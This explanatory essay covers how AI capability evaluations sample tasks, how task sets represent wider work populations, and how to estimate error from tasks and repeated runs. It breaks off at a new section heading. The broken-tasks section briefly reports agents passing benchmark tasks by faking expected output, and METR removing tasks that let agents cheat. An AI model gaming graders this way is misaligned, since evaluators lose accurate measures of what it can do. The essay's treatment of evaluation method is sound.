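# Task samples in AI capability evaluations: how they represent wider task populations, and how to score per-task forecasts

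## Tasks, populations and forecasts: the basic ideas

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. The evaluator gives the system a limited number of tasks, scores the results and reports a summary, usually the share of tasks that the system passed. Developers and regulators rely on the results to decide whether a system is safe to release, and organisations rely on them to judge whether it can take over some of their work (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*).

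These people want to know how the system will do on work it has not yet attempted, and care little about the test tasks for their own sake. For this reason, Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that evaluation is a form of prediction, and compares it to university admissions, where a test score matters because it helps predict how the applicant will later do in courses the test did not cover.

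Such a prediction can concern a whole body of work (what share of next month's support tickets will the system resolve?) or a single task (will it resolve this ticket?). A prediction about the whole body of work depends on how the tested tasks relate to the untested ones. A prediction about a single ticket has to be stated as a probability, and we need a way to tell good probabilities from bad ones.

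### The parts of an evaluation

A task is a self-contained piece of work with instructions, an environment and a rule for deciding success. In software, a typical task consists of a copy of a program, a description of a bug and a set of automatic tests that the repaired program must pass. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking task. The system may finish by writing that the flight is booked, but the rule should check for a reservation in the airline's database. A rule can also reject a good solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task in a customer-service benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the solution the rule was written to accept.

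How much work counts as one task is a convention. METR, a research nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, requires a task to be a coherent unit that nobody could trivially split up. So METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Burden uses "task" to mean a whole activity, such as finding a way through mazes, and calls each maze an "instance", while most evaluations of agents would count each maze as a separate task.

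An agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop. An evaluation result describes the model and scaffold together, under the evaluator's limits on time and computation, and the same model may do better or worse in another scaffold. METR tries out scaffolds on a small development set and picks a suitable one for each model before the main test.

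A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Language models do not produce the same output every time, so an agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Careful evaluators therefore make several runs per task. METR makes six, or about a thousand runs for each agent. The task set is the set of tasks the evaluator uses, and a benchmark is a published task set with a scoring method.

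The tasks in the set are numbered from 1 to n, and i stands for any one of them. The outcome of a run on task i, written yᵢ, is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The agent's success probability on task i, written pᵢ, is the share of runs it would pass if the evaluator could repeat the run indefinitely. The evaluator can't observe pᵢ directly, only the pass rate over a handful of runs. An agent with a success probability of 0.9 passes six independent runs out of six about 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), so passing all six is weak evidence that the agent never fails the task.

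The pass rate over the whole task set estimates the average success probability on it:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

A per-task forecast, written fᵢ, is a probability, stated before the run, that the agent will pass task i. The forecaster may be a person, a statistical model or the agent itself. The forecast is an estimate of pᵢ, the agent's actual probability of success on the task, and it can be wrong. Even a forecaster who knew pᵢ exactly could not be sure how the next run would end, unless pᵢ were 0 or 1. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of a forecast's quality, so forecasters collect many outcomes and average a score such as the Brier score, the squared difference between fᵢ and the outcome yᵢ.

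### From the task set to a wider population

The target population is the set of all tasks about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion, with a weight for each. The weights can follow how often each task comes up, or, as Burden points out, they can give extra room to the tasks that matter most. A company that wants to know how many support tickets an agent will resolve should weight by frequency. If the same company worries about a rare error that would ruin a customer, it should give the tasks where that error can happen far more weight than their frequency would. The agent has not changed, but its average has. Writing wⱼ for the weight of task j in the population, with all the weights adding up to 1, the population average is

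P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … , over every task in the population.

Nobody has a complete list of a population such as "software engineering work", so evaluators draw tasks from a sampling frame, which is the list or source they do have. Similarly, a pollster who wants to reach registered voters and dials numbers from a telephone directory will miss voters with unlisted numbers, reach some people who are not registered, and have two chances of reaching a household with two lines. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from bug reports and requests filed with popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. A task's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in the task set. For a fault in a bank's private payment system, that probability is zero, even though the fault may well belong to the population a reader of the score has in mind.

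Anyone who uses a pass rate to draw conclusions about the target population relies on the representativeness assumption, which is that the average success probability over the task set is close to the weighted average success probability over the population (p̄ ≈ P).

This assumption requires only that the averages agree, not that the task set resemble the population in every respect. Whether they agree depends on the agent, so a task set can satisfy the assumption for one agent and violate it for another. Suppose a company's work is 80% programming and 20% clicking through websites, and a task set contains equal numbers of both. An agent that passes 60% of each kind scores 60% on the task set and would score 60% on the company's work. Another agent passes 90% of the programming tasks and 30% of the website tasks. It also scores 60% on the task set but would score 78% on the company's work.

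The assumption came into AI evaluation from an older practice in machine learning, in which researchers built a model for one purpose, such as sorting photographs, and tested it on data held back from the same collection. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes a model's error on the evaluation data from its expected error on the distribution behind them. Inferring the second from the first requires that the data are a sample from that distribution and that the developer did not train on them. The assumption is often roughly true for a photo sorter. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that it fails for general-purpose language models, because no fixed benchmark can represent everything people use them for.

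### Random, purposive and convenience samples

Whether the assumption is plausible depends a good deal on how the tasks got into the set.

A random sample is chosen by chance, and every member of the frame has a known probability of selection. A factory inspector who uses a random-number generator to decide which bottles to pull off the line has a random sample of that day's bottles. Because she knows the selection probabilities, she can calculate how far the sample average is likely to be from the average for all the bottles made that day.

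A purposive sample contains items that someone picked for a reason. A driving examiner chooses a route with a roundabout, a steep hill and a busy junction because he wants to see how the learner copes with them, although most driving involves none of these. The untypical route suits his purpose, but the learner's errors per mile on it are not a forecast of her errors per mile on ordinary trips. The same applies when evaluators pick tasks at the edge of what present systems can do.

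A convenience sample contains whatever was easiest to collect, as when a reporter gauges public opinion by questioning people outside the newspaper's office at lunchtime. The selection follows no design, and nobody can tell which way it is biased without knowing a lot about who walks past.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that 27.0% used convenience sampling, while 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides the population into groups and samples within each. The review also shows how reusing existing problems can unintentionally bias a result. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems contain numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A benchmark that reuses these problems would not predict how well a model does with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

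A purposive or convenience sample can still come close to the population average, but the evaluator has to use what she knows about the tasks to argue that it does. If she draws the tasks at random from the frame, she can calculate how far the sample average is likely to be from the frame's average, but this calculation doesn't cover tasks that the frame leaves out.

### Why an average is not enough

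Suppose that the representativeness assumption holds perfectly and an agent's average success probability is 50%, on the task set and in the population alike. A manager who has to decide what to hand over to the agent still lacks something essential. Agent A passes every task half the time. Agent B always passes one half of the tasks and always fails the other half. With one run per task, both produce a column of results with about as many ones as zeros, and no analysis of that column alone could tell them apart. Repeated independent runs do:

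| | Agent A (pᵢ = 0.5 on every task) | Agent B (pᵢ = 1 on half, 0 on half) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected pass rate | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks passed at least once in three runs | 87.5% | 50% |
| Tasks passed in all three runs | 12.5% | 50% |

If results are easy to check, the manager can give agent A any task and run it again after a failure. Rerunning agent B wastes money, so it makes more sense to give B the half of the tasks that it always passes and keep the other half for people. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that humans and agents can divide the work when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks, but not when it fails unpredictably at the same rate.

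The contrast also affects calculations that start from an average. Anthropic's guide calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per run has about a 42% chance of passing three runs in a row (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). This is correct for a single task with a success probability of 0.75. But if 75% is an average over tasks, and the agent always passes three quarters of them and always fails the rest, it passes three runs in a row on 75% of the tasks.

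The difference between agents A and B is greater when the stakes are high. Suppose that a success gains G and an unnoticed failure loses L. Delegating a task is worthwhile on average when its success probability exceeds L / (G + L). In a note on the limits of its own method, METR (2026) estimates that tasks where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot need a success probability of 98% or more to be worth automating. In this simple model, a 98% threshold means that the loss from a failure is 49 times the gain from a success. Agent A meets this threshold on none of the tasks, and agent B meets it on half of them.

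Real agents lie somewhere between A and B. METR reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If "always" means in all of METR's usual six runs, some tasks in the first two groups probably have success probabilities of 0.9 or 0.1 rather than 1 or 0. Still, 50% would be a poor estimate of the agent's chance of success on most of these tasks.

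The manager can use agent B's pattern only if they know which half a task belongs to before handing it over. Repeated runs show this for tasks in the task set, but the manager's task is usually new. If nothing about a new task shows which half it is in, the first run has a 50% chance of success with B, just as it does with A. The manager therefore needs a per-task forecast, which is the probability that this agent will succeed at this task, estimated from what can be seen in advance, such as how long the task would take a person or how the agent did on similar work.

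### Three questions behind one number

Evaluators often have to use a single pass rate to answer three different questions: how well the agent does on the tested tasks, on similar tasks, and on the tasks that someone will actually give it.

*New Report*, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a technical publication in February 2026, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the broader universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The estimates for the two can be nearly the same while their uncertainty differs. Uncertainty about benchmark accuracy comes only from variation between runs, and enough repeated runs will shrink it to almost nothing. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because another draw would have contained different questions, and only adding more questions can reduce that part.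 NIST found that one model's lead over another can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

The phrase "tasks like these" is also vague. When evaluators write tasks by hand, they don't draw them from an actual list, so the wider population is partly imagined. METR acknowledges that the distribution underlying its own suite is "not super well-defined".

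More runs, or more tasks from the same source, will not show how well the agent handles the tasks people will actually give it. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) describes the problem as a mismatch between the benchmark distribution and the deployment distribution. When the two differ, the score is an unreliable guide to real use, especially in rare situations with serious consequences.

METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in expert working time, at which a fitted curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's note gives a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of about 11. METR obtained the interval by resampling its tasks at random and recomputing the horizon many times. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty about tasks like these, mostly software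 and research problems, and doesn't cover how results might differ on other kinds of task. When METR applied the same method to tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

Per-task forecasts face the same difficulty. A forecaster's reputation rests on an average score over some set of tasks, and a good score on short, cleanly specified programming problems is evidence about forecasts for problems of that sort. Whether the forecaster would do as well on the tasks a manager deals with depends on how those tasks relate to the ones in the sample.

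## How the population is defined and the tasks are chosen

To build a task set, an evaluator decides which tasks the result should be about, finds a source of such tasks, picks or writes individual tasks, discards the unsuitable ones and checks the rest. Each step can make the average success probability on the task set differ from the population average, and readers cannot tell from the final pass rate which step did so or by how much.

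### A precedent from personnel testing

Military psychologists faced the same problem in the 1980s, when the US armed services built hands-on tests of how well enlisted people did their jobs. A military job could consist of up to 800 tasks, and a test lasting six to eight hours could cover only 15 to 30. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) examines how the services chose which tasks to test.

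The book's central concept is content representativeness, the extent to which a test's tasks, and the performance they call for, represent the whole job. A test can lack representativeness because the tester chose the wrong tasks, or because she chose the right ones but left out something essential when turning them into test items. An example of the second problem is a grenade-launcher test that covers everything except whether the soldier hits the target.

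The Navy's test for radiomen shows how the selection worked. Researchers compiled a task list from training documents, earlier job analyses and the judgement of experienced supervisors, and watched radiomen at work to check that the list was complete. They left out duties common to the whole Navy and some tasks that were impractical to test, and worked with a list of 124. Sixteen experts sorted these into piles by similarity, which yielded four groups. The largest, preparing and processing messages, had 69 tasks. In a survey, radiomen and supervisors rated how important, complicated and error-prone each task was and how much time it took. The researchers then picked 15 of the most critical tasks, taking account of the groups, and replaced four of them after experts reviewed the selection.

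Supporters of this method, called purposive sampling, argued that with room for so few tasks, a random draw could easily miss essential parts of the job, and that officials would reject a test that did not look like the job. The committee behind the book preferred stratified random sampling, with experts defining the groups, because it gives conclusions about the whole job a known margin of error. Experts' idea of a typical task may reflect what they have supervised lately, and panels in the Army and the Navy disagreed substantially about which tasks were critical. The Marine Corps adopted random sampling, but purposive sampling remained far more common.

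The committee also proposed a check on purposive samples. Suppose that researchers have recorded some feature, such as importance, for every task in the job. If they drew n tasks at random, the average importance of the sample would vary around the average for the whole job with a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of importance across all the tasks. A purposive sample more than two standard errors from the whole-job average is unrepresentative in that respect. The book gives averages for a purposive sample of 22 radioman tasks, and the last column below follows from them:

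| Feature | All 124 tasks | 22 selected tasks | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of radiomen who had performed the task | 36.2% | 59.7% | +5.1 |
| Frequency (rating) | 3.00 | 3.53 | +3.2 |
| Importance (rating) | 3.42 | 3.54 | +1.0 |
| How often people get it wrong (rating) | 1.50 | 1.56 | +1.0 |
| How complicated it is (rating) | 1.80 | 1.71 | −1.6 |

The selection resembles the whole job in importance, errors and complexity, but strongly favours common tasks. That could suit a tester who wants an average weighted by task frequency, but it could be a fault if rare tasks matter just as much.

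The check requires a complete list of the job's tasks and the features of each. Evaluators of AI agents rarely have such a list, so they collect tasks in other ways.

### Tasks that experts write

Task authors can design each task from scratch, with only a general description of the work they have in mind. METR's suite is the best-known example. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe its first version, a collection of 170 tasks that call for skills used in research and software engineering:

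| Source | Tasks | Human working time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Make a program that fine-tunes a language model run faster |

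The HCAST tasks fall into 46 families, groups of similar tasks such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. Results within a family tend to be correlated. METR therefore weights each task by 1/√m, where m is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine tasks counts three times as much as a family of one, instead of nine times.

The SWAA developers wrote the tasks before seeing any model attempt them, to avoid favouring what models found easy or hard. They later removed five of the original 71 because more than one human tester had failed them.

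METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so it also collected more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, mostly from paid professionals who received bonuses for success and speed. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. A few very slow attempts raise this mean less than they would raise an ordinary average. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially the long ones, where people failed most often. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers had no usable human time, so they estimated one.

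The current version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and changed 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR had no rigid criteria for selecting the new tasks, and it thinks they probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The estimated doubling time of leading models' time horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 days on the new one, although the two estimates rest on somewhat different sets of models.

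### Tasks taken from records

An evaluator can also search records of work that people have already done. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from GitHub and, according to Kwa and colleagues, keeps those with clear instructions and results that a program can check. SWE-Lancer consists of 1,400 freelance programming jobs from the online marketplace Upwork, with payments totalling more than $1 million.

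A record of work on GitHub or Upwork is good evidence that somebody wanted the work done. Upwork records also include a price, which an evaluator can use as a weight. But a lot of work leaves no usable record. If an engineer talks a colleague out of a bad design in conversation, nothing appears on GitHub. Upwork jobs are ones that a client could describe and hand over to a stranger, which isn't true of much of the work inside a company. Developers may also have trained their models on public records. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private to reduce this risk.

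### Tasks from a list of occupations

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, is closer to the personnel testers' job analysis because it starts from official statistics on the American economy. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) first selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages.

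To identify these occupations, they took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and had a language model label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The result was a list of 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

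The selection up to this point follows explicit rules that another team could repeat, but the tasks themselves depended on the judgement of the people who wrote them. OpenAI recruited professionals with 14 years' experience on average and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. These professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, each with a request, often some reference files, and a finished product of the kind they would deliver. At least three reviewers checked every task. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published a "gold" subset of 220, or five per occupation.

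The experts matched their requests to O\*NET tasks to get broad coverage, rather than drawing tasks at random. The gold subset covers 208 of the 1,470 O\*NET tasks that the paper counts, about 14%. Experts rated how representative each task was of their occupation, and the average over the full set was 4.4 out of 5. This is good evidence that professionals recognise the tasks as part of their work, but not that the set contains them in the right proportions. Every occupation contributes the same number of tasks, so a plain average gives each occupation 1/44 of the weight, whatever its share of employment or wages.

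*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a paper on how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy, adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, and cautions that they are not a GDP-weighted sample. It also gives a median human time of 2.34 hours for GDPval tasks, while Patwardhan and colleagues give 5 hours for the gold subset. The estimated length of a task can therefore depend heavily on who makes the estimate.

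### Tasks captured from current work

Engineers can also produce tasks as a by-product of their normal work. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the code and writes a line or two about her goal. Afterward, a language model expands her note into full instructions and drafts grading criteria, which she corrects. An agent then attempts the job from the saved copy, and she compares its work with her own. Because she has just done the job, she can judge another solution much faster than an outsider could. This makes it practical to include tasks that no automatic test can grade.

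Kwa and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories, all real work for its staff, and gave them to three models from 2024. The repository's maintainers graded the results by hand, as they would a colleague's work, from 0 (needs fundamental changes) to 1 (acceptable as it stands). One issue contained two separate jobs, which made six tasks. All three models scored zero or close to it on four of these, and the best model averaged at least 0.875 on each of the other two. This looks more like agent B, which always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, than like agent A, which passes every task half the time.

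Terminal Bench, which tests agents at a computer's command line, began in a similar way. According to *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), most of the first Terminal Bench tasks were things a contributor had once had to do at work.

Tasks from current work are real and recent, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data. But they represent only the work of the people who take part, and those people decide which tasks to record. If an engineer gives up on a task halfway, she has no finished solution to compare with the agent's, so the task will probably be left out.

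### How often benchmarks sample at random

*Measuring what Matters* gives the broadest view of how researchers choose tasks in practice. The reviewers started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts then checked each article by hand, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered the same questions about each.

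Many benchmarks combine several methods of selection, so the shares in the middle column add up to more than 100%:

| How the researchers chose tasks | At least in part | Exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: deliberate choice within a defined space of tasks | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: every choice follows a stated rule, such as a date range | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

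The share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling is uncertain. The review's results section lists 12.3% that relied on it entirely and "another" 27.0% that used it in part, but its recommendations give 27.0% as the total. Individual classifications are uncertain too. When two reviewers independently answered the questions for the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

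Targeted and criterion sampling are both purposive, so purposive selection is the most common approach here, as it was in the armed services. Even the random samples represent only the frames they were drawn from. For example, one benchmark in the review draws texts at random from an online collection of scientific papers, so its results generalise to that collection.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query to answer someone's question. About 41% used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. 42.6% reused material from existing benchmarks, along with any biases in it. The review covers peer-reviewed conference papers, so it may miss benchmarks that companies release on their own.

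### What the filters remove

Evaluators discard many of the candidate tasks, whichever method supplies them, usually for sensible practical reasons. But the discarded tasks differ systematically from the ones that remain.

Automatic grading is probably the most important filter. Evaluators who run many agents many times need a program to do the grading, which rules out tasks whose goal is unclear or whose result is hard to check. Bercovich tells task authors to reject anything with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". Kwa and colleagues note that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. This filter probably removes more long tasks than short ones, because a ten-minute repair usually has a clear end, while people on a project of several weeks often have to work out what they want as they go. The long tasks that remain may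 therefore be unusually well defined and easy to check for their length. This matters for the score because METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the result as a whole.

GDPval avoids this filter by having experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which. But this method takes a lot of expert time. For the main results, experts made nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 for each model, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. The method is also imprecise, because pairs of experts agreed only 71% of the time.

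Benchmark makers also filter tasks by difficulty for current models, often dropping those that every model passes because they don't help to rank the models. Kwa and colleagues give two examples, HellaSwag (common-sense reasoning) and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions), both of which used the best models of the time to filter out easier questions. This filtering can distort scores. Suppose someone runs agent B once on every task in a population and keeps only the half that it fails. B will score 0% on this set, although it passes 50% of the population. If the tasks are instead filtered with agent A, A will still score about 50% on those that remain, because chance decided which tasks it failed. The distortion therefore depends on how consistent the agent is, and it is usually worst for the models used to filter the tasks.

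Task selection can also favour models. Most HCAST tasks require no vision, because AI systems were relatively better at working with text when METR assembled the suite.

A third filter is that tasks must be self-contained, with everything the agent needs in the instructions and accompanying files. This excludes work that depends on a colleague's answer or on knowledge built up over years in a job. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out tasks that involve communication between people, personal information, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge. In METR's suite, no task involves other agents, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

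GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. People also work more slowly without context. On the issues from METR's own repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and one repair that took a maintainer 5 minutes took a contractor 81. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

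Finally, evaluators drop tasks that are too expensive, dangerous or slow to run. In the military tests, they dropped almost all the live-fire tasks because of cost or safety. The Navy and the Air Force also let people explain some jet engine work aloud instead of doing it, because a mistake on a real engine could be expensive. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) describes a task that required the agent to install Windows XP on a simulated computer. It was left out of the first official version of Terminal Bench because it took too long to run. Few of METR's tasks punish a single mistake, partly because human attempts at such tasks would be more expensive to collect.

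### Hard tasks and typical tasks

Many benchmark designers do not aim for typical tasks. Bercovich argues that a benchmark should be "adversarial, difficult, and legible", and compares a good task to an interview question for a principal engineer. The rubric for the third version of Terminal Bench generally excludes tasks that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days. It would presumably exclude the repair that took METR's maintainer five minutes, although a maintainer may make many such repairs in a week.

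The standard for difficulty also rises as models improve. Bercovich writes that many tasks that seemed reasonable for the second version would now be too easy. A model's score can therefore fall from one version to the next even if neither the model nor real-world work has changed.

The military researchers wanted to find out whether the services' entrance examination predicted job performance, and some favoured tasks of moderate difficulty because people's scores would differ most on them. The National Research Council warned that a correlation based on unrepresentative tasks might be wrong, and it distinguished ranking people from measuring how much of the job each person can do. The same distinction applies to agents. Tasks at the edge of what models can do are an efficient way to find out which model is better, which is a good reason to prefer them, but they are a poor guide to ordinary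 performance.

The guidelines also call for realism. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich requires that somebody gets paid to do the task and that a professional would recognise it as part of their job. These criteria apply to each task separately, so a set of tasks that all meet them can still be unrepresentative of the wider population.

Some designers aim for tasks closer to ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues report that most HCAST tasks are meant to be realistic rather than as hard as possible, and they expect someone with a few years' professional experience to be able to solve most of them.

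### Broken tasks

The last step is to check that the tasks work, and in particular that the grading rules accept correct solutions and reject worthless ones. Bercovich and colleagues audited five public benchmarks for command-line agents and found that agents could pass more than 15% of the tasks without doing the work, for instance by faking the expected output.

Careful evaluators have this problem too. In its update, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and redefined 40 others, about a third in total. The usual reasons for changes were confusing instructions, opportunities for the agent to cheat, and scoring errors.

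Selecting for difficulty makes faulty tasks more common, because a task that rejects correct solutions looks very hard. Bercovich has seen tasks go from very hard to very easy once someone fixed a bug in them, and therefore recommends reading the records of failed runs to find out whether the agent failed because the task was hard or unfair. This work is slow, and some of the best Terminal Bench tasks took their author and reviewer well over forty hours.

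### Can a general benchmark have a population?

All these methods assume that the evaluator can name a target population, at least roughly, but many benchmarks claim to measure something much broader, such as reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* classed 321 benchmarks as tests of a general capability and 118 as tests of a specific application. Where a benchmark's makers defined what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were open to dispute.

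One can object that a general benchmark has no definable population. Nobody can list all the tasks that require reasoning, so the benchmark's tasks have no inclusion probabilities. Nor can anyone say how much each task should count, so there is no population average for the task set to match. If this is right, the claim that such a benchmark is representative has no clear meaning, however many tasks it includes.

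Evaluators can instead name a bounded population, as the Navy did with its 124 radioman tasks and OpenAI did with the 44 occupations in GDPval. This answers the objection for claims about that population, but the objection still applies to more general claims. GDPval can support conclusions about computer-based, fully specified tasks in certain American occupations, but conclusions about "knowledge work" need a further argument.

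Even a bounded population can be hard to define precisely. O\*NET lists types of work, such as "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests", and a type like this covers many specific pieces of work, some much harder than others. An evaluator who samples types still has to choose a specific piece of work to represent each one.

A company is often in a better position because it has records of its own work. If it has 10,000 closed support tickets, it can number them and draw 200 at random, which gives every ticket a 2% chance of selection. The agent's pass rate on those 200 then estimates its pass rate on all 10,000, provided somebody grades every ticket drawn, including the ones that are hard to grade.

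## How much a representative sample can tell

Suppose the company draws its 200 tickets at random and the agent resolves 120 of them, a pass rate of 60%. Random selection prevents a systematic bias towards easy or hard tickets, but the pass rate still depends partly on chance. Another draw would have contained different tickets, and the agent might have resolved a different number of the same tickets on another run.

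### Two sources of chance error

Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a large population and makes K independent runs on each. The pass rate on task i can differ from the population average P for two reasons. First, the task may be easier or harder for the agent than the average task. This contributes Var(pᵢ), the variance of the agent's success probability across the population. Second, the agent may have been lucky or unlucky in its runs. A single run has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging over K runs divides this by K. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add up, and averaging over n independent tasks divides the total by n:

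Variance of the mean pass rate = ( Var(pᵢ) + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / K ) / n

E stands for the average over the population, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. If n is reasonably large, the observed pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval, meaning that about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the population average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the formula for language models by treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population".

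With one run per task, the two parts always add up to P(1 − P), so the standard error is √(P(1 − P)/n). For the company, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035, and the interval runs from 53% to 67%. The size of the population hardly matters, so the interval would be almost the same if the company had drawn its 200 tickets from 10 million.

Suppose agent A has a 50% chance of passing each task on any run, while agent B always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest. With one run per task, their measured pass rates have the same standard error. A's error comes entirely from random variation between runs, so ten runs on each of 20 tasks are as good as one run on each of 200. Repeating runs doesn't reduce B's error, which comes entirely from the choice of tasks.

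### New tasks or more runs

GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which METR divides roughly into thirds (always passed, always failed and mixed), give a more realistic example. Suppose that the success probabilities in the three groups are 1, 0 and 0.5. The average is then 0.5, the variance between tasks is (0.5² + 0.5² + 0²)/3 ≈ 0.167, and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.083. The formula gives these standard errors:

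| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, 1 run each | 30 | 0.091 |
| 30 tasks, 6 runs each | 180 | 0.078 |
| 30 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.075 |
| 60 tasks, 1 run each | 60 | 0.065 |
| 180 tasks, 1 run each | 180 | 0.037 |

Going from one run per task to six on the same 30 tasks reduces the standard error by 15%. Doubling the number of tasks to 60, with one run each, reduces it by 29% and takes a third as many runs. Even with six runs each, 30 tasks leave a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%.

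The value of 0.5 for the mixed third is a guess. Repeated runs help less than the table shows if the success probabilities in this group vary around 0.5, and more if some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" passed have a true success probability of, say, 0.9.

Measurements on other tasks give similar results. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the least consistent one. The limit in the GPT-5 example is 18%.

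These are short, single-answer problems, and agents can be less consistent on longer work. *AgentLens* (2026) tested a mid-range model five times on each of 32 coding scenarios and got mixed results on 16 of them, although the researchers chose a model they expected to be inconsistent. For an agent built on Claude Sonnet, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs on the same task. By the formula, repeating each task could narrow that agent's interval by at most 12%.

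Evaluators still have good reasons to repeat runs. One is that a new task often costs far more than another run. Zhou and colleagues show that, for a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is

K = √( (E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] / Var(pᵢ)) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run) )

In the GPT-5 example, the first ratio is 0.5, so six runs per task are optimal if a new task costs 72 times as much as a run. That cost ratio seems plausible for tasks that experts have to write, check and attempt. The other reason to repeat runs is that a single run per task cannot distinguish agent A from agent B. Zhou and colleagues find that two or three runs are enough to estimate the two parts of the variance reasonably well.

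Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to remove the variation between runs. Doing so can increase the variance between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right on a question is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, so its chance of being right on each question becomes 0 or 1. The variance between questions then triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

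Lowering the temperature may not make an agent consistent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and finds that single-run pass rates have standard deviations of more than 1.5 percentage points, even at temperature zero. An improvement of two or three points in a single run may therefore be noise.

### Matching the interval to the question

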